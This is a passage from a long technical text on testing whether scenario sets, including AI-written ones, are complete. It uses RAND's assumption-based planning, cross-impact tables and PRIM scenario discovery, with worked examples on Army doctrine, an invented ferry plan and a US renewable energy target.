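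Some later steps make the scenario set less complete. A screening step excludes pathways that backslide after improving, rush to the target late, or make large jumps without a credible explanation. Ten simulated stakeholders then choose one pathway, with instructions that favour reaching net zero by 2050. This may be a fair way to choose a preferred future, but a company deciding whether to build a hydrogen pipeline would want to see the pathway in which policy is reversed, which the screen is designed to remove. The procedure adds two to four extreme cases, but they describe only the year 2050.

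Ross later reran the German data, treating the table of scores as uncertain, to look for outcomes that are rare under the central scores but plausible if those scores are wrong. He warns against treating the resulting pathways as output from a validated model, because they are structured judgment carried forward in time. If an AI panel supplies the scores, that judgment is a step further removed from people with direct experience of power grids. Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, use a language model, GPT-5 by default, to build a similar table for a related method, and analyse the table with conventional programs. This at least confines the model's errors to the scores, which people can inspect.

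The climate studies suggest a way to test such scores. The 13-factor study split its experts' judgments into two panels to see how much the results depended on the choice of experts. An experimenter could give a language model the same definitions, ask for the same 1,404 scores, and compare its 1,000 most consistent combinations with those of each panel. If the model's list differed from both by about as much as the panels' lists differed from each other, the model would be a tolerable substitute for an expert panel. The published results may be in the model's training data, so an unpublished table would make a fairer test.

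### Checking an AI-written set

To check the waste plant's four scenarios in this way, the town's planners would need a list of drivers from a source other than the chatbot that wrote the scenarios, because the chatbot would probably leave out the same things again. If they chose population, waste per resident, packaging rules, the price of rented capacity and the neighbouring town's contract, with two states each, there would be 32 combinations and 80 scores, which would take one person well under an hour. Two people, or two different models, should score the table separately and write a reason beside each score, leaving a blank instead of a zero where they don't know.

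The planners then translate each story into a row of five states. If a story never mentions the contract, they should mark that state as missing rather than assume that the neighbour stays. A program lists the consistent combinations, repeats the search with the doubtful scores raised and lowered by one point, and reports the combinations that no story matches.

The neighbour's decision probably depends on no other driver in the list. If so, both of its states have a sum of zero, the tie rule allows either, and combinations in which the neighbour leaves can appear among the unmatched ones. The same applies to any driver that the others do not influence, so if the town's drivers are mostly independent, nearly all 32 combinations will pass. The filter is useful where drivers influence each other, as energy, growth and technology do.

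The last step is to run each unmatched combination through the spreadsheet and see whether the plant still costs less than renting. This lets the planners distinguish gaps that matter, such as the end of the contract, from harmless ones, such as a change in packaging rules.

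## Assumption-based planning for the US Army

Assumption-based planning starts from what a plan needs to be true. A cross-impact table, by contrast, can identify hundreds of combinations missing from a scenario set before anyone asks which of them would hurt the plan.

James Dewar and Morlie Levin devised the method at RAND in 1987 for the US Army, according to Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). The Army was running an exercise called Army 21 to work out how it would need to fight up to 30 years later. Its planners extended current trends into a most likely world and planned for that. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in an earlier report also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, accept this approach where the most likely world has a chance of about 50 per cent or more. No single world is nearly that likely over 30 years, so planning for only one is a gamble. The end of the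 Cold War soon showed the risk, because the enemy that American planners had taken for granted for 40 years disappeared.

### The five steps

The first step is to list what the plan takes for granted. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption broadly, as any assertion about the future that underlies a plan, even one that everybody regards as a fact. They applied this step to AirLand Battle-Future, a draft doctrine from September 1990 about how the Army would fight over the next 15 years. They read the documents, interviewed the drafters at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, eight of which the drafters had left unstated.

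The second step narrows the list to assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, the planner supposes it is false and asks whether the plan would have to change significantly. (The 1993 report used the word "important", which Dewar later replaced.) The doctrine assumed, for example, that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent heavily on preparing for this, but it would operate in the same way if it had to fight alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The doctrine also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. This assumption was load-bearing, because the doctrine would be in serious trouble if they were not.

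Dewar and colleagues published nine of the 23 assumptions as examples, and judged in retrospect that only the unstated ones among them were arguably load-bearing. The sample is small, and the same people picked and judged the examples. Still, the pattern makes sense, since someone who has written an assumption down has at least had the chance to consider what happens if it fails.

An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the planning period. The event need not be likely, because under deep uncertainty people may never agree on a probability but can often agree that something could happen before, for example, 2040. For decades the Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list five ways this could have ended: the threat could have vanished, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the troops to leave,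 American voters could have forced a withdrawal, or the United States could have disbanded its army. The threat vanished, although planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

Only four assumptions went through to the later steps: that the Army would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability, that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons, surveillance and mobility, that its long-range weapons would be effective, and that the doctrine would cover most of what the Army did.

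The third step is to choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption weakening. For example, if another country demonstrated a technology that could defeat precision-guided weapons, it would still need time to put it into service, and planners could roughly estimate when that would happen. Some assumptions have hardly any good signposts. A three-day Army workshop tried to find one for the United Nations taking over America's role as the world's policeman, but no single event would have settled the matter. One UN intervention might mean little, and even several in a row would leave room for argument.

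In the fourth step, planners look for shaping actions, which influence whether an assumption holds. For example, to keep its long-range weapons effective, the Army could spend more on research into countermeasures and ways to defeat them. In the fifth step, planners look for hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. Dewar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picnic. Nobody can stop the rain, so there is no shaping action, but the hosts can hedge by clearing a space indoors and putting the barbecue under the eaves.

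Hedging is the most laborious step because it requires a new plan for a world in which the assumption has already failed. Workshop participants wrote such worlds for the four assumptions. For the one in which the UN used regional armies to keep the peace, they redesigned the US Army around a small combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic work, and a group of regular soldiers to train the reserves. They preferred this world to the existing one. Each of these worlds is a scenario built on the failure of a particular assumption.

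An organisation doesn't have the resources to take every action at once, so Dewar and colleagues sort actions by timing. An action can wait if a signpost will give enough warning to carry it out, or if the action would still be useful after the assumption has failed. Planners should consider any other action now. They should also check that a hedge doesn't undermine a shaping action. For example, someone facing a wild animal might stand firm to scare it off (a shaping action), but backing away to get a head start (a hedge) would undermine that.

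In *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, Iley and Bil compared the method with others used by engineers and risk managers. They found no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail, and no review after planning ends. The first criticism is a little harsh, given the five ways the Army could have left Europe. The second is stronger, because Dewar and colleagues expect the list to improve each time an organisation repeats its planning, and a council that plans a ferry service may do so only once in 20 years.

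### Finding assumptions nobody wrote down

The check depends on the list from the first step, and the hardest assumptions to list are those the planners don't know they are making. To find these, Dewar and colleagues rely partly on close reading. They look for statements about what the organisation will do and ask what each implies about the world. Statements that reflect a choice work best. For example, an army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about its future enemies. A promise to produce soldiers of the highest quality reveals no such belief, since no army would plan for the opposite.

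Word searches help find a plan's assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar A Tool for Reducing Avoidable Surprises* (2026), Lessonist's unsigned summary of Dewar's book, recommends searching for "will", which often introduces a belief about the future, and "must", which often introduces a belief about what the organisation can or has to do. It also recommends tracing each action back to a stated belief, because an expensive action without one probably rests on an assumption that nobody wrote down. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) added a similar step when they applied the method to Force XXI, the Army's next long-range concept, because that plan was still incomplete.

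Planners can also find assumptions by working through the tasks in a plan. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall, 2011) does this for a military evacuation of civilians from a foreign country. Collecting people at designated points assumes that they can get there. Moving them to safety assumes that a safe place is available and that there are enough ships and aircraft. If the plan uses hired aircraft, it also assumes that contractors will still come when there is shooting. For each assumption, Marshall asks what happens if it is wrong and how sensitive the result is to it. An assumption deserves more attention if a small error in it would cause a large change in the outcome.

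To find events that might break an assumption, RAND ran a Delphi exercise in which participants imagined waking after 30 years asleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to work out what the Army's missions and ways of fighting had become, and could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Sixteen people started and 14 finished all three rounds. In the second round they saw each other's questions and wrote new ones, and in the third they ranked their own questions and explained how the answers would affect the Army.

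The exercise leaves out current events, so participants can't extend them. With only ten questions, they also have reason to ask only about facts that would change their answer, so the questions come close to a list of consequential possibilities. One participant asked whether the United States was still the world's policeman, which led to the UN scenario. However, all the participants worked at RAND and almost half were serving Army officers, so they may have shared some habits of thought.

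Dewar also suggests showing the list to an outsider, with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. This takes less effort, and he says it turns up some of the most critical unstated assumptions. Unlike the students with the pruned fault trees, the outsider reads the list to add to it.

There is little evidence that assumption-based planning prevents surprises. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans seemed to assume that the economic boom of the late 1990s would continue. His team pointed this out in late 2000, and the head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished. In another case, the team found that Army doctrine assumed a continuing American lead in long-range weapons, and the drafters revised the doctrine to address that assumption. The lead later became more secure. Dewar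 picked both examples himself, and he admits that nobody can directly count the surprises the method has prevented.

### From assumptions to a check on a scenario set

Dewar and colleagues use broken assumptions to generate scenarios. A planner can also use the assumptions to check scenarios written by other people or an AI system. The planner lists the load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions as the rows of a table and the scenarios as the columns, then marks each cell where the scenario breaks the assumption. If a row has no marks, the set leaves out the consequential possibility that this assumption fails.

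Here is an illustration, in which the plan, the scenarios and all the figures are invented. An island council asks a chatbot for a plan to modernise its ferry service, and receives this:

> The council will replace its two diesel ferries with electric ones in 2030 and run them until 2050. The new ferries cost €30 million. A state grant will pay €12 million, and a 20-year loan at 4 per cent will cover the rest, at €1.3 million a year. Electricity will cost €0.9 million a year less than diesel, and the surplus from summer visitors' fares will supply the other €0.4 million. The council will install a fast charger at the harbour. Crews will retrain over the winter.

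The council has reserves that could cover a shortfall of €0.3 million a year.

Searching for "will" finds the assumptions about the grant, the price of electricity, the visitors and the retraining. Tracing actions back to beliefs finds two more. One is that the grid company will lay a stronger cable to the harbour, without which the charger is useless. The other is that the supplier will still be making batteries in about 2040, when ferries that run until 2050 will need new ones. The ten questions reveal the last assumption, that there will be no bridge, because an islander who slept until 2050 and wanted to know how the ferries had done would surely ask whether one had been built.

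The next step is to apply the two tests to each assumption. The grant is load-bearing because without it the council would borrow all €30 million and pay €2.2 million a year, a shortfall of €0.9 million. If a bridge opened in 2040, the ferries would have few passengers and the council would still owe €10.7 million. Retraining is not load-bearing, because if it took six months longer the council could hire temporary crews for €0.1 million. The need to reach the mainland is load-bearing, but no plausible event would remove it by 2050. Six assumptions pass both tests.

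The chatbot has also written four scenarios, based on the number of visitors and the price of electricity. In the last one, a slump keeps visitors away and the state cancels the grant.

| Assumption | Many visitors, cheap electricity | Many visitors, dear electricity | Few visitors, cheap electricity | Few visitors, dear electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity saves €0.9 million a year | | Breaks | | Breaks |
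| Visitors' fares leave €0.4 million a year | | | Breaks | Breaks |
| The state pays the grant | | | | Breaks |
| The harbour has a stronger cable by 2030 | | | | |
| The supplier still makes the batteries in 2040 | | | | |
| No bridge opens before 2050 | | | | |

The last three rows have no marks. In all four stories the ferries can charge, get new batteries and find passengers, although the stories look varied and one is fairly grim.

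A blank cell can mean that the cable arrives on time in the story or that the story never mentions it. Either way, the set does not show the council what happens if the cable is late. Whoever fills in the table should copy out the sentence that breaks the assumption before marking a cell. Otherwise, they could mark the cable's cell in every column because of a vague line about "infrastructure challenges".

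The grant fails only in the fourth scenario, where the electricity saving and the visitors' fares are lost too. A council reading that scenario learns that a slump would be very bad, but not that losing the grant alone would leave it €0.9 million a year short. Dewar and colleagues make the same objection to planning for a single worst case, because if one of its threats fades, nobody can tell which preparations to drop. A stricter check would require, for each assumption, at least one scenario in which it alone fails.

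The council can now add a scenario for each empty row and take it through the remaining steps. Suppose the grid company has to order the cable by mid-2028, and the council uses that deadline as a signpost. If the council must order the ferries in 2027, the warning will come after it has committed the money. Under the timing rule, it should hedge now, for instance by arranging to keep the diesel ferries in service until the cable is live. As a shaping action, it could offer the grid company money towards laying the cable early.

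### What the table cannot show

Because the table covers only threats to one plan, it misses consequential opportunities. Suppose the price of electric ferries falls by €8 million by 2033. This breaks none of the six assumptions, and no row would prompt anyone to consider it. Yet if the grant was still available, the council could have come out €5.3 million ahead by keeping its old ferries for three more years and spending an extra €2.7 million on diesel.

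Dewar and colleagues say they designed the method to avoid risk, because a military planner must worry more about what could go wrong than about missed opportunities. They allow for assumptions that fail in a welcome way, but the method finds an opportunity only if it would break an assumption already on the list. A partial remedy is to draw up a table of assumptions for each rival plan. The rows for "Wait until 2033" would be that prices will fall, that the old ferries will last and that the state will hold the grant open. *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies* (Aaron, Trujillo and colleagues, 2008) examined whether the method could improve the debate between rival strategies in this way. The method would still miss a plan that nobody has proposed.

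The load-bearing test also takes assumptions one at a time. The council's reserves would cover a fall of €0.2 million a year in either the electricity saving or the surplus from visitors, but not the €0.4 million shortfall if both happened. Dewar and colleagues recognise this problem, but six assumptions can fail in 63 different combinations, so they advise planners to examine combinations only when there is a clear reason. They mention cross-impact tables as perhaps the most explicit way of handling the problem. The two methods can be combined by using the assumptions as the drivers, with "holds" and "fails" as their states.

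Some plans contain too few choices to check. RAND once applied the method to an early version of the Army's modernisation plan, which ranked everything the Army would want if it had unlimited money. The results were unsatisfactory because the list covered almost any future and so assumed very little. Once the Army had cut the list to fit a budget, its choices revealed what it believed. An AI system asked for a strategy without a budget can easily produce a similarly unconstrained list. The council would do better to give the chatbot a spending limit and ask what it left out as a result.

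A list of assumptions also has a model boundary. Dewar claims that starting from the most load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions gives greater confidence that a set of scenarios covers the most important ones, but not that the set will be complete.

### Asking a language model for the assumptions

The simplest way to fill in the rows would be to ask the chatbot that wrote the ferry plan what the plan assumes. Suppose it lists the first five assumptions and leaves out the bridge. Two rows of the table are then empty, so the council adds one scenario with a late cable and another with no batteries. Every row now has a mark and the set passes, but the bridge is missing from the plan, the scenarios and the check because the model overlooked it.

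It is hard to predict how often this would happen. AbsenceBench, which uses deleted lines, is a poor guide, because a model can infer the cable from the charger but can't infer one line of a poem from another in the same way. The comprehensiveness tests by Dejl and colleagues are a closer comparison, because the model had background documents. For the ferry plan, these would include the grid company's investment programme and the state's transport plan, which might well mention a bridge. Researchers have also used AI to look for contestable assumptions in British appraisals of cancer drugs, where its findings can be compared with those of expert committees.

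To test a particular model, a planner can copy the first step of the Army study. Two people who know an unpublished plan well list its assumptions, separating the stated from the unstated. The model then makes its list, and the planner counts the matches for each kind. Suppose the plan has 15 stated and eight unstated assumptions, as the Army's doctrine did, and the model finds 14 of the stated ones and two of the unstated ones. Its recall is 70 per cent overall but only 25 per cent for the unstated assumptions, which are the reason for the test. As with planted omissions, the planner should limit the number of guesses the model can make.

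Dewar and colleagues argue that finding the assumptions takes people who know the organisation, while outsiders may be better at thinking of events that could break them. The council could therefore have its harbour master and treasurer draw up the rows, and give the ten-question exercise to several different models that have not seen the plan. Each model would be told only that an island had two ferries in 2030, and could ask ten questions to find out what had happened to them by 2050. If a question concerns something that no row covers, the council should check whether it has been assuming the answer.

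## Scenario discovery on a US renewable energy target

The ferry plan's assumptions can fail in 63 combinations, too many for a committee to work through but not for a computer with a model of the ferry's finances. Lempert and his colleagues at RAND use models this way in their plan-first approach, called robust decision making.

Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (2009) presents the method as a loop. Analysts find the conditions where a plan does badly, change the plan to limit the damage, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a very wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

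In scenario discovery, analysts run a simulation model of the plan many times with different inputs, mark the runs in which the plan fails, and use a statistical program to describe the conditions those runs have in common. That description becomes a scenario, which covers a group of related failures, whereas a safety engineer may want only the most likely failure.

In a workshop, participants vote out most of their drivers before working out any consequences. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, argue that this step loses plausible combinations. In scenario discovery, analysts first use the model to compute the consequences of all its inputs, then discard the inputs that made no difference.

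### The 25 per cent target

Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated the method in 2010 on a proposal for the United States to get 25 per cent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know when this policy would become unacceptably expensive. An earlier RAND study had concluded that the country could reach the target without much extra spending only if renewable technology and the production of biomass (crops, wood and plant waste turned into fuel) improved significantly. An official couldn't tell from this conclusion how much improvement would be enough, or which shortfalls would matter most.

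Bryant and Lempert used the model from that study, which calculates the policy's cost and its effect on greenhouse gas emissions. They varied nine inputs, with these ranges:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Cost of producing biofuel | $67 to $134 per unit |
| Supply of cheap biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons |
| Distribution of the biomass supply | 0 to 1 |
| Biofuel yield | 80 to 100 gallons per ton |
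| Response of oil supply to price (elasticity) | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Response of motorists' fuel demand to price (elasticity) | −0.2 to −0.8 |
| Electricity produced alongside biofuel | 0 to 2 kWh per gallon |
| Shift in the oil supply curve | −10 to +10 per cent |
| Backstop price of biomass | $90 to $200 per ton |

An elasticity of −0.2 means that a 10 per cent rise in the price of fuel cuts demand by about 2 per cent, and −0.8 means a cut of about 8 per cent. The backstop price is what further biomass costs once the cheap supply has run out.

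Even three values for each input would make 19,683 combinations. Bryant and Lempert used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. This gives every input an even spread of values, although the runs include only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Of the 882 resulting runs, 89 were high-cost. The sampling gives equal weight to every part of each range, and nobody had agreed on how likely each part was, so this 10 per cent share is not the probability that the policy would fail.

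### Peeling a box

To describe where the 89 failures lie, Bryant and Lempert used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. PRIM looks for a box, meaning a set of upper and lower limits on some of the inputs, inside which failures are common. Two measures show how good a box is. If F is the set of failing runs, B is the set of runs inside the box, and vertical bars count the runs in a set, then:

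coverage = |B ∩ F| / |F|

density = |B ∩ F| / |B|

Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains, and density is the share of the runs in the box that fail. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) notes that machine learning researchers call these measures recall and precision. The failing runs serve as the reference list, but a model produces the list instead of a person.

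The procedure has five steps:

1. The program draws a box around all 882 runs. Its coverage is 1, because no failure lies outside it, and its density is 89/882, or 0.10.
2. It tries cutting a thin slice off the box. Nine inputs give 18 possible slices, one at the top and one at the bottom of each range. If a slice is a tenth of the runs, the first cut removes about 88.
3. It makes the cut that leaves the highest density. Suppose, for illustration, that the 88 runs with the most responsive motorists include no failures, and the 88 with the highest biofuel yields include nine. The first cut would leave 89 failures in 794 runs (0.112) and the other 80 in 794 (0.101), so the program cuts off the responsive motorists.
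4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 on the smaller box until another cut would leave too few runs. Some versions then try moving each limit outwards again, and keep the change if density does not fall.
5. The analyst looks at all the boxes produced along the way and chooses one.

The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut loses little data. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software library EMA Workbench, applies PRIM to Bryant and Lempert's data. Its results differ slightly from theirs because it uses different software. The table shows four of the boxes, with the numbers of runs calculated from the shares the tutorial reports.

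| Box | Runs inside | High-cost runs inside | Coverage | Density | Inputs limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting box | 882 | 89 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Box 21, with one limit dropped | 95 | 68 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Box 21 | 87 | 67 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Last box | 45 | 45 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 6 |

The boxes form a curve when coverage is plotted against density, and choosing one requires deciding whether it is worse to miss high-cost runs or to include runs that are not high-cost. An official who wants a reliable alarm would choose the last box, because every run in it is high-cost. Someone looking for gaps in a plan should accept some false alarms to capture more of the high-cost runs. The last box is also harder to use than one with a shorter description, because it needs limits on six inputs.

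The tutorial follows Bryant and Lempert in choosing box 21, then drops the limit on the cost of producing biofuel, for reasons given below. In the remaining scenario, cheap biomass stays below 756 million tons, further biomass costs at least $150 a ton, and a 10 per cent rise in the price of fuel cuts demand by no more than 4.2 per cent. These three conditions reinforce each other, because the target forces fuel companies to buy biomass at any price, and motorists who keep driving as much as before pay for it.

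### The failures outside the box

A scenario written from the last box would leave out 44 of the 89 failures, while the three-condition scenario leaves out 21. The usual next step is to set aside the runs in the chosen box and look for a second box among the rest. The tutorial tries this on the remaining 787 runs, and the best value it finds is 0.35, well below its threshold of 0.8. The tutorial calls this value coverage, but it is probably a density, since 17 failures in 48 runs give that figure and no whole number of failures out of 21 does.

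The tutorial also analyses the data with classification and regression trees (CART), an older method that divides all the runs into regions instead of searching for one good box. The results show where those 21 failures are and that they aren't randomly scattered. The table combines the two regions with the most responsive motorists into one row.

| Fall in fuel demand if the price rises 10 per cent | Backstop price of biomass | Biofuel yield per ton | Runs | High-cost runs |
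|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 to 8 per cent | Any | Any | 528 | 1 |
| 3.2 to 4.4 per cent | Under $144 | Any | 91 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 4.4 per cent | $144 to $171 | Any | 44 | 4 |
| 3.2 to 4.4 per cent | Over $171 | Any | 46 | 20 |
| 2 to 3.2 per cent | Under $148 | Under 89 gallons | 44 | 10 |
| 2 to 3.2 per cent | Under $148 | Over 89 gallons | 45 | 0 |
| 2 to 3.2 per cent | Over $148 | Any | 84 | 54 |

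Ten failures occurred with a backstop price below $148, so the three-condition scenario, which starts at $150, excludes them. In all ten, motorists hardly cut back and each ton of biomass yielded little fuel. An official who read only the PRIM scenario could conclude that moderately priced biomass makes the policy safe, and would be wrong in those ten runs. Only 10 of the 44 runs in that region failed, so the conditions are a warning sign but not a reliable predictor.

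Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen describe a similar shortfall in work on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the climate storylines that the 13-factor study examined. Another team had run a model of the world economy 286 times and sorted the runs by the pathway each resembled. For one of the five pathways, the PRIM box contained only 13 of the 28 matching runs.

### Scoring an AI-written set

*Discovering plausible energy and economic futures under global change* points out that it is hard to tell whether a handful of written scenarios spans the possible outcomes. With a database of model runs, planners can at least measure how many of a plan's failures the set contains. They represent each scenario as a box in the model's input space and compute the boxes' combined coverage. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, define coverage for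 several regions this way, counting a run inside two boxes only once.

Suppose an official asks a chatbot for four scenarios about the 25 per cent target. The scenarios here are invented, but the run counts come from the table of regions.

- **Green Harvest.** Motorists switch to buses and smaller cars as soon as fuel gets dearer. This story matches the first row, with 528 runs and one failure.
- **Steady Progress.** Motorists cut back moderately and further biomass costs $120 a ton. This is the second row, with 91 runs and no failures.
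- **Farm Breakthrough.** Motorists hardly cut back, but biomass costs $120 a ton and yields 95 gallons. This is the sixth row, with 45 runs and no failures.
- **Pain at the Pump.** Motorists hardly cut back and further biomass costs $180 a ton. This is the last row, with 84 runs and 54 failures.

Pain at the Pump is the only story in which the policy becomes too expensive. It contains 54 of the 89 failures, so the set has a coverage of 0.61. Its density is 0.64. The one failure in Green Harvest should not count, because readers learn nothing about how the policy fails from a story in which it goes well.

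The table also shows which stories to add. Of the 35 missing failures, 20 are in the region where motorists cut back moderately and additional biomass costs more than $171 a ton. A fifth story set there would raise coverage to 74/89, or 0.83, and lower density to 74/130, or 0.57. A sixth, about poor yields, would raise coverage to 0.94 and lower density to 0.48.

Planners should always report density along with coverage, because vague stories score well on coverage. The story "biofuel disappoints and energy costs soar", for example, sets no limits on any input. Its box is the whole space, so its coverage is 1 but its density is 0.10, the same as that of the starting box.

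Placing the stories takes the most judgement. Whoever does it should write down a range for each input, along with the sentence from the story that supports it. If a story doesn't mention an input, that input keeps its full range. A story that gives exact values will almost certainly match none of the 882 runs, so the planner has to widen each value to a range, for example the third of the input's full range that contains it. "Motorists hardly cut back" could reasonably mean an elasticity above −0.3 or above −0.4, and the choice could change whether a good many runs match the story. Two people should therefore place the stories separately and report both scores.

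A language model could do the placing, as long as the simulation decides whether the policy fails. To test the language model, a planner can write a story from a known box, such as the three-condition scenario, and check whether the model recovers limits near $150, 756 million tons and −0.42. Ross and Ross combined the two kinds of model in the opposite way, using a language model to supply the scores behind their German energy pathways. An analyst could mark the pathways that miss the net-zero target and run PRIM on them, but the boxes would be only as accurate about Germany as the simulated experts were.

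Planners could also have a program choose the scenarios. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to build sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. Such a set could still miss a narrow range of conditions in which one particular plan fails, so the set is worth scoring against that plan too.

### How reliable the boxes are

A program that compares 18 cuts at every step will sometimes find one that looks good by luck. This overfitting matters for completeness because readers will take each unnecessary limit to mean that the plan is safe on the other side of it. Bryant and Lempert test for it with what they call a quasi-p-value. Box 21 in the tutorial includes a limit on the cost of producing biofuel. The box has 67 failures in 87 runs with this limit and 68 in 95 without it. If 87 runs came at random from a population where 68 in 95 fail, they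 would include 67 or more failures about 16 per cent of the time. Luck could easily explain the limit, so the tutorial drops it. For the other three limits, the chance is below one in 100,000. The values are "quasi" because the program picked the limits by searching the same runs that the test uses, which makes luck look less likely than it is.

Another check is to repeat the search on random samples of the runs. In the tutorial's ten repeats, limits on cheap biomass, the backstop price and motorists' response appeared every time, and a limit on the shift in oil supply never did. The results for the same nine inputs are less reassuring in Kwakkel's *A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, where every input, including the shift in oil supply, reappeared in at least half of the repeats. Inputs that hardly matter can apparently end up in a box fairly often,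 depending on how far the analyst continues the peeling.

The boxes are also unstable when there are few runs, and Arzamasov explains why. If each cut removes a share α of the remaining runs, the next slice after j cuts contains n = α(1 − α)^j × N runs, where N is the initial number of runs. If the true failure rate in a slice is μ, the estimate of that rate has a variance of μ(1 − μ)/n. With 882 runs and cuts of a tenth, the first slice has 88 runs, but after 20 cuts a slice has only about 11. If the true failure rate there is 60 per cent, the estimate is typically off by 15 percentage points, and the program uses such estimates to choose between slices. Latin hypercube sampling should reduce the error somewhat.

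One remedy is to do more runs, as in *Large ensemble exploration of global energy transitions under national emissions pledges* (2025), which applies scenario discovery to 5,760 runs of a detailed global model. When each run takes a lot of computation, Arzamasov proposes training a random forest, a statistical model made of many decision trees, on the existing runs. The forest then labels many new input combinations as failing or not, and PRIM searches the labelled combinations. In tests on simulations of an electrical grid and 32 mathematical functions, this cut the number of simulation runs needed by 75 per cent on average. But the forest can't make up for a kind of failure that none of the original runs reached.

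Inputs with only a few possible values cause a different problem. If a ferry plan depends on whether a bridge opens, for example, excluding one outcome removes half the runs. That cut can raise density more than any thin slice, so the simplest version of PRIM tends to choose it, even though it discards many failures. To correct for this, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen divide the gain in density by the number of runs removed. On 20,000 runs of a model of Europe's energy system with 46 uncertain inputs, this produced boxes with better coverage and better density.

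Researchers have also tried replacing PRIM with a many-objective search. PRIM raises density and leaves the analyst to balance it against coverage and simplicity afterwards, whereas the many-objective search looks for boxes that are good on all three at once and can reject any box with a poor quasi-p-value. In an article with the same title as the slides, Kwakkel (2019) reports that this search did slightly better than an improved PRIM but found essentially the same regions. The search also needed much more computing.

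Each side of a box limits a single input, so boxes describe some failures poorly. If expensive biomass does harm only when yields are low enough to offset any saving elsewhere, the border between success and failure runs diagonally. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, ter Horst and colleagues (2025) tested a kind of decision tree that can draw diagonal borders. It did not outperform PRIM and CART on eight artificial shapes for which they knew the right answer. They also tried it on a model of the European Union's energy transition, where its complicated rules turned out to be equivalent to simple one-input rules. For a planner, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the choice of what to analyse with it.

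A scenario's density and coverage depend heavily on how failure is defined. Suppose that the 89 high-cost runs are those that exceed a limit of $10 billion a year, and that 180 runs exceed a limit of $8 billion, including 90 of the 95 in the three-condition box. (The dollar figures and the 180 and 90 are invented.) Lowering the limit to $8 billion raises the box's density from 0.72 to 0.95 but lowers its coverage from 0.76 to 0.50, so the same scenario now leaves out half the failures. The model also calculates emissions, and a run in which the policy costs little but hardly cuts emissions counts as a success under the cost test. People who disagree about what the policy is for will therefore disagree about which runs belong in F.

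ter Horst and colleagues describe analysts who use limits on several outcomes at once, or repeat the whole process for different outcomes. The second approach suits deep uncertainty better, because nobody has to settle the disagreement first. A planner would score the AI-written set once for each definition of failure and look at the lowest coverage.

### Failures the model cannot produce

These remedies improve the description of the 882 runs, but none can add a failure that the model is unable to produce. The first version of the RAND study came out in November 2006, and *Study* (2006), a report in the trade publication Environmental Protection, lists some of its limits. The researchers assumed that the country would introduce renewable energy nationally and at the lowest cost, not piecemeal. They left out off-road vehicles and the fuel for trains and jets. If the real costs had come from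 each state writing its own rules, no combination of inputs to such a model would have shown it. Three weeks after publication, RAND announced that it was revising the study because of errors in the model and its numerical assumptions.

The simplest way to widen the model boundary is to turn a constant into an input. If the waste plant's planners let the neighbour's contribution vary from 0 to 12,000 tonnes, failures appear in the first batch of runs. For the renewable energy target, the analysts could add an input for the extra cost of piecemeal rules.

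AI-written stories can help find these constants because a chatbot is not limited to the nine inputs. In one story, for example, Congress might abandon the target halfway, after companies have built the refineries, and in another a drought might destroy two harvests in a row. The model cannot represent the first because it takes the policy as given. It can represent the second only partly, as a smaller supply of cheap biomass. Whoever maps the stories to the inputs should list everything that does not fit instead of scoring it as zero, since each item is either irrelevant to the cost or a candidate for a new input.

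Adding inputs to the model will usually lower a scenario set's score even if the set stays the same. Suppose the model now includes the cost of piecemeal rules, and a new batch of 882 runs has 160 failures, 60 of them in Pain at the Pump (the 160 and 60 are invented). The chatbot's coverage would drop from 0.61 to 0.38. A planner who wants a high score can therefore get one by leaving inputs out, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same model, the same ranges and the same definition of failure.

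## Searching for failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system

In the renewable energy study, about one run in ten failed, so 882 runs spread evenly over the inputs were enough to show which conditions the failures shared. Spreading runs evenly works badly when failures are rare. In one large set of simulations, aircraft fitted with ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, came dangerously close in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters. A random sample of 882 such encounters would contain no failures about 86 per cent of the time.

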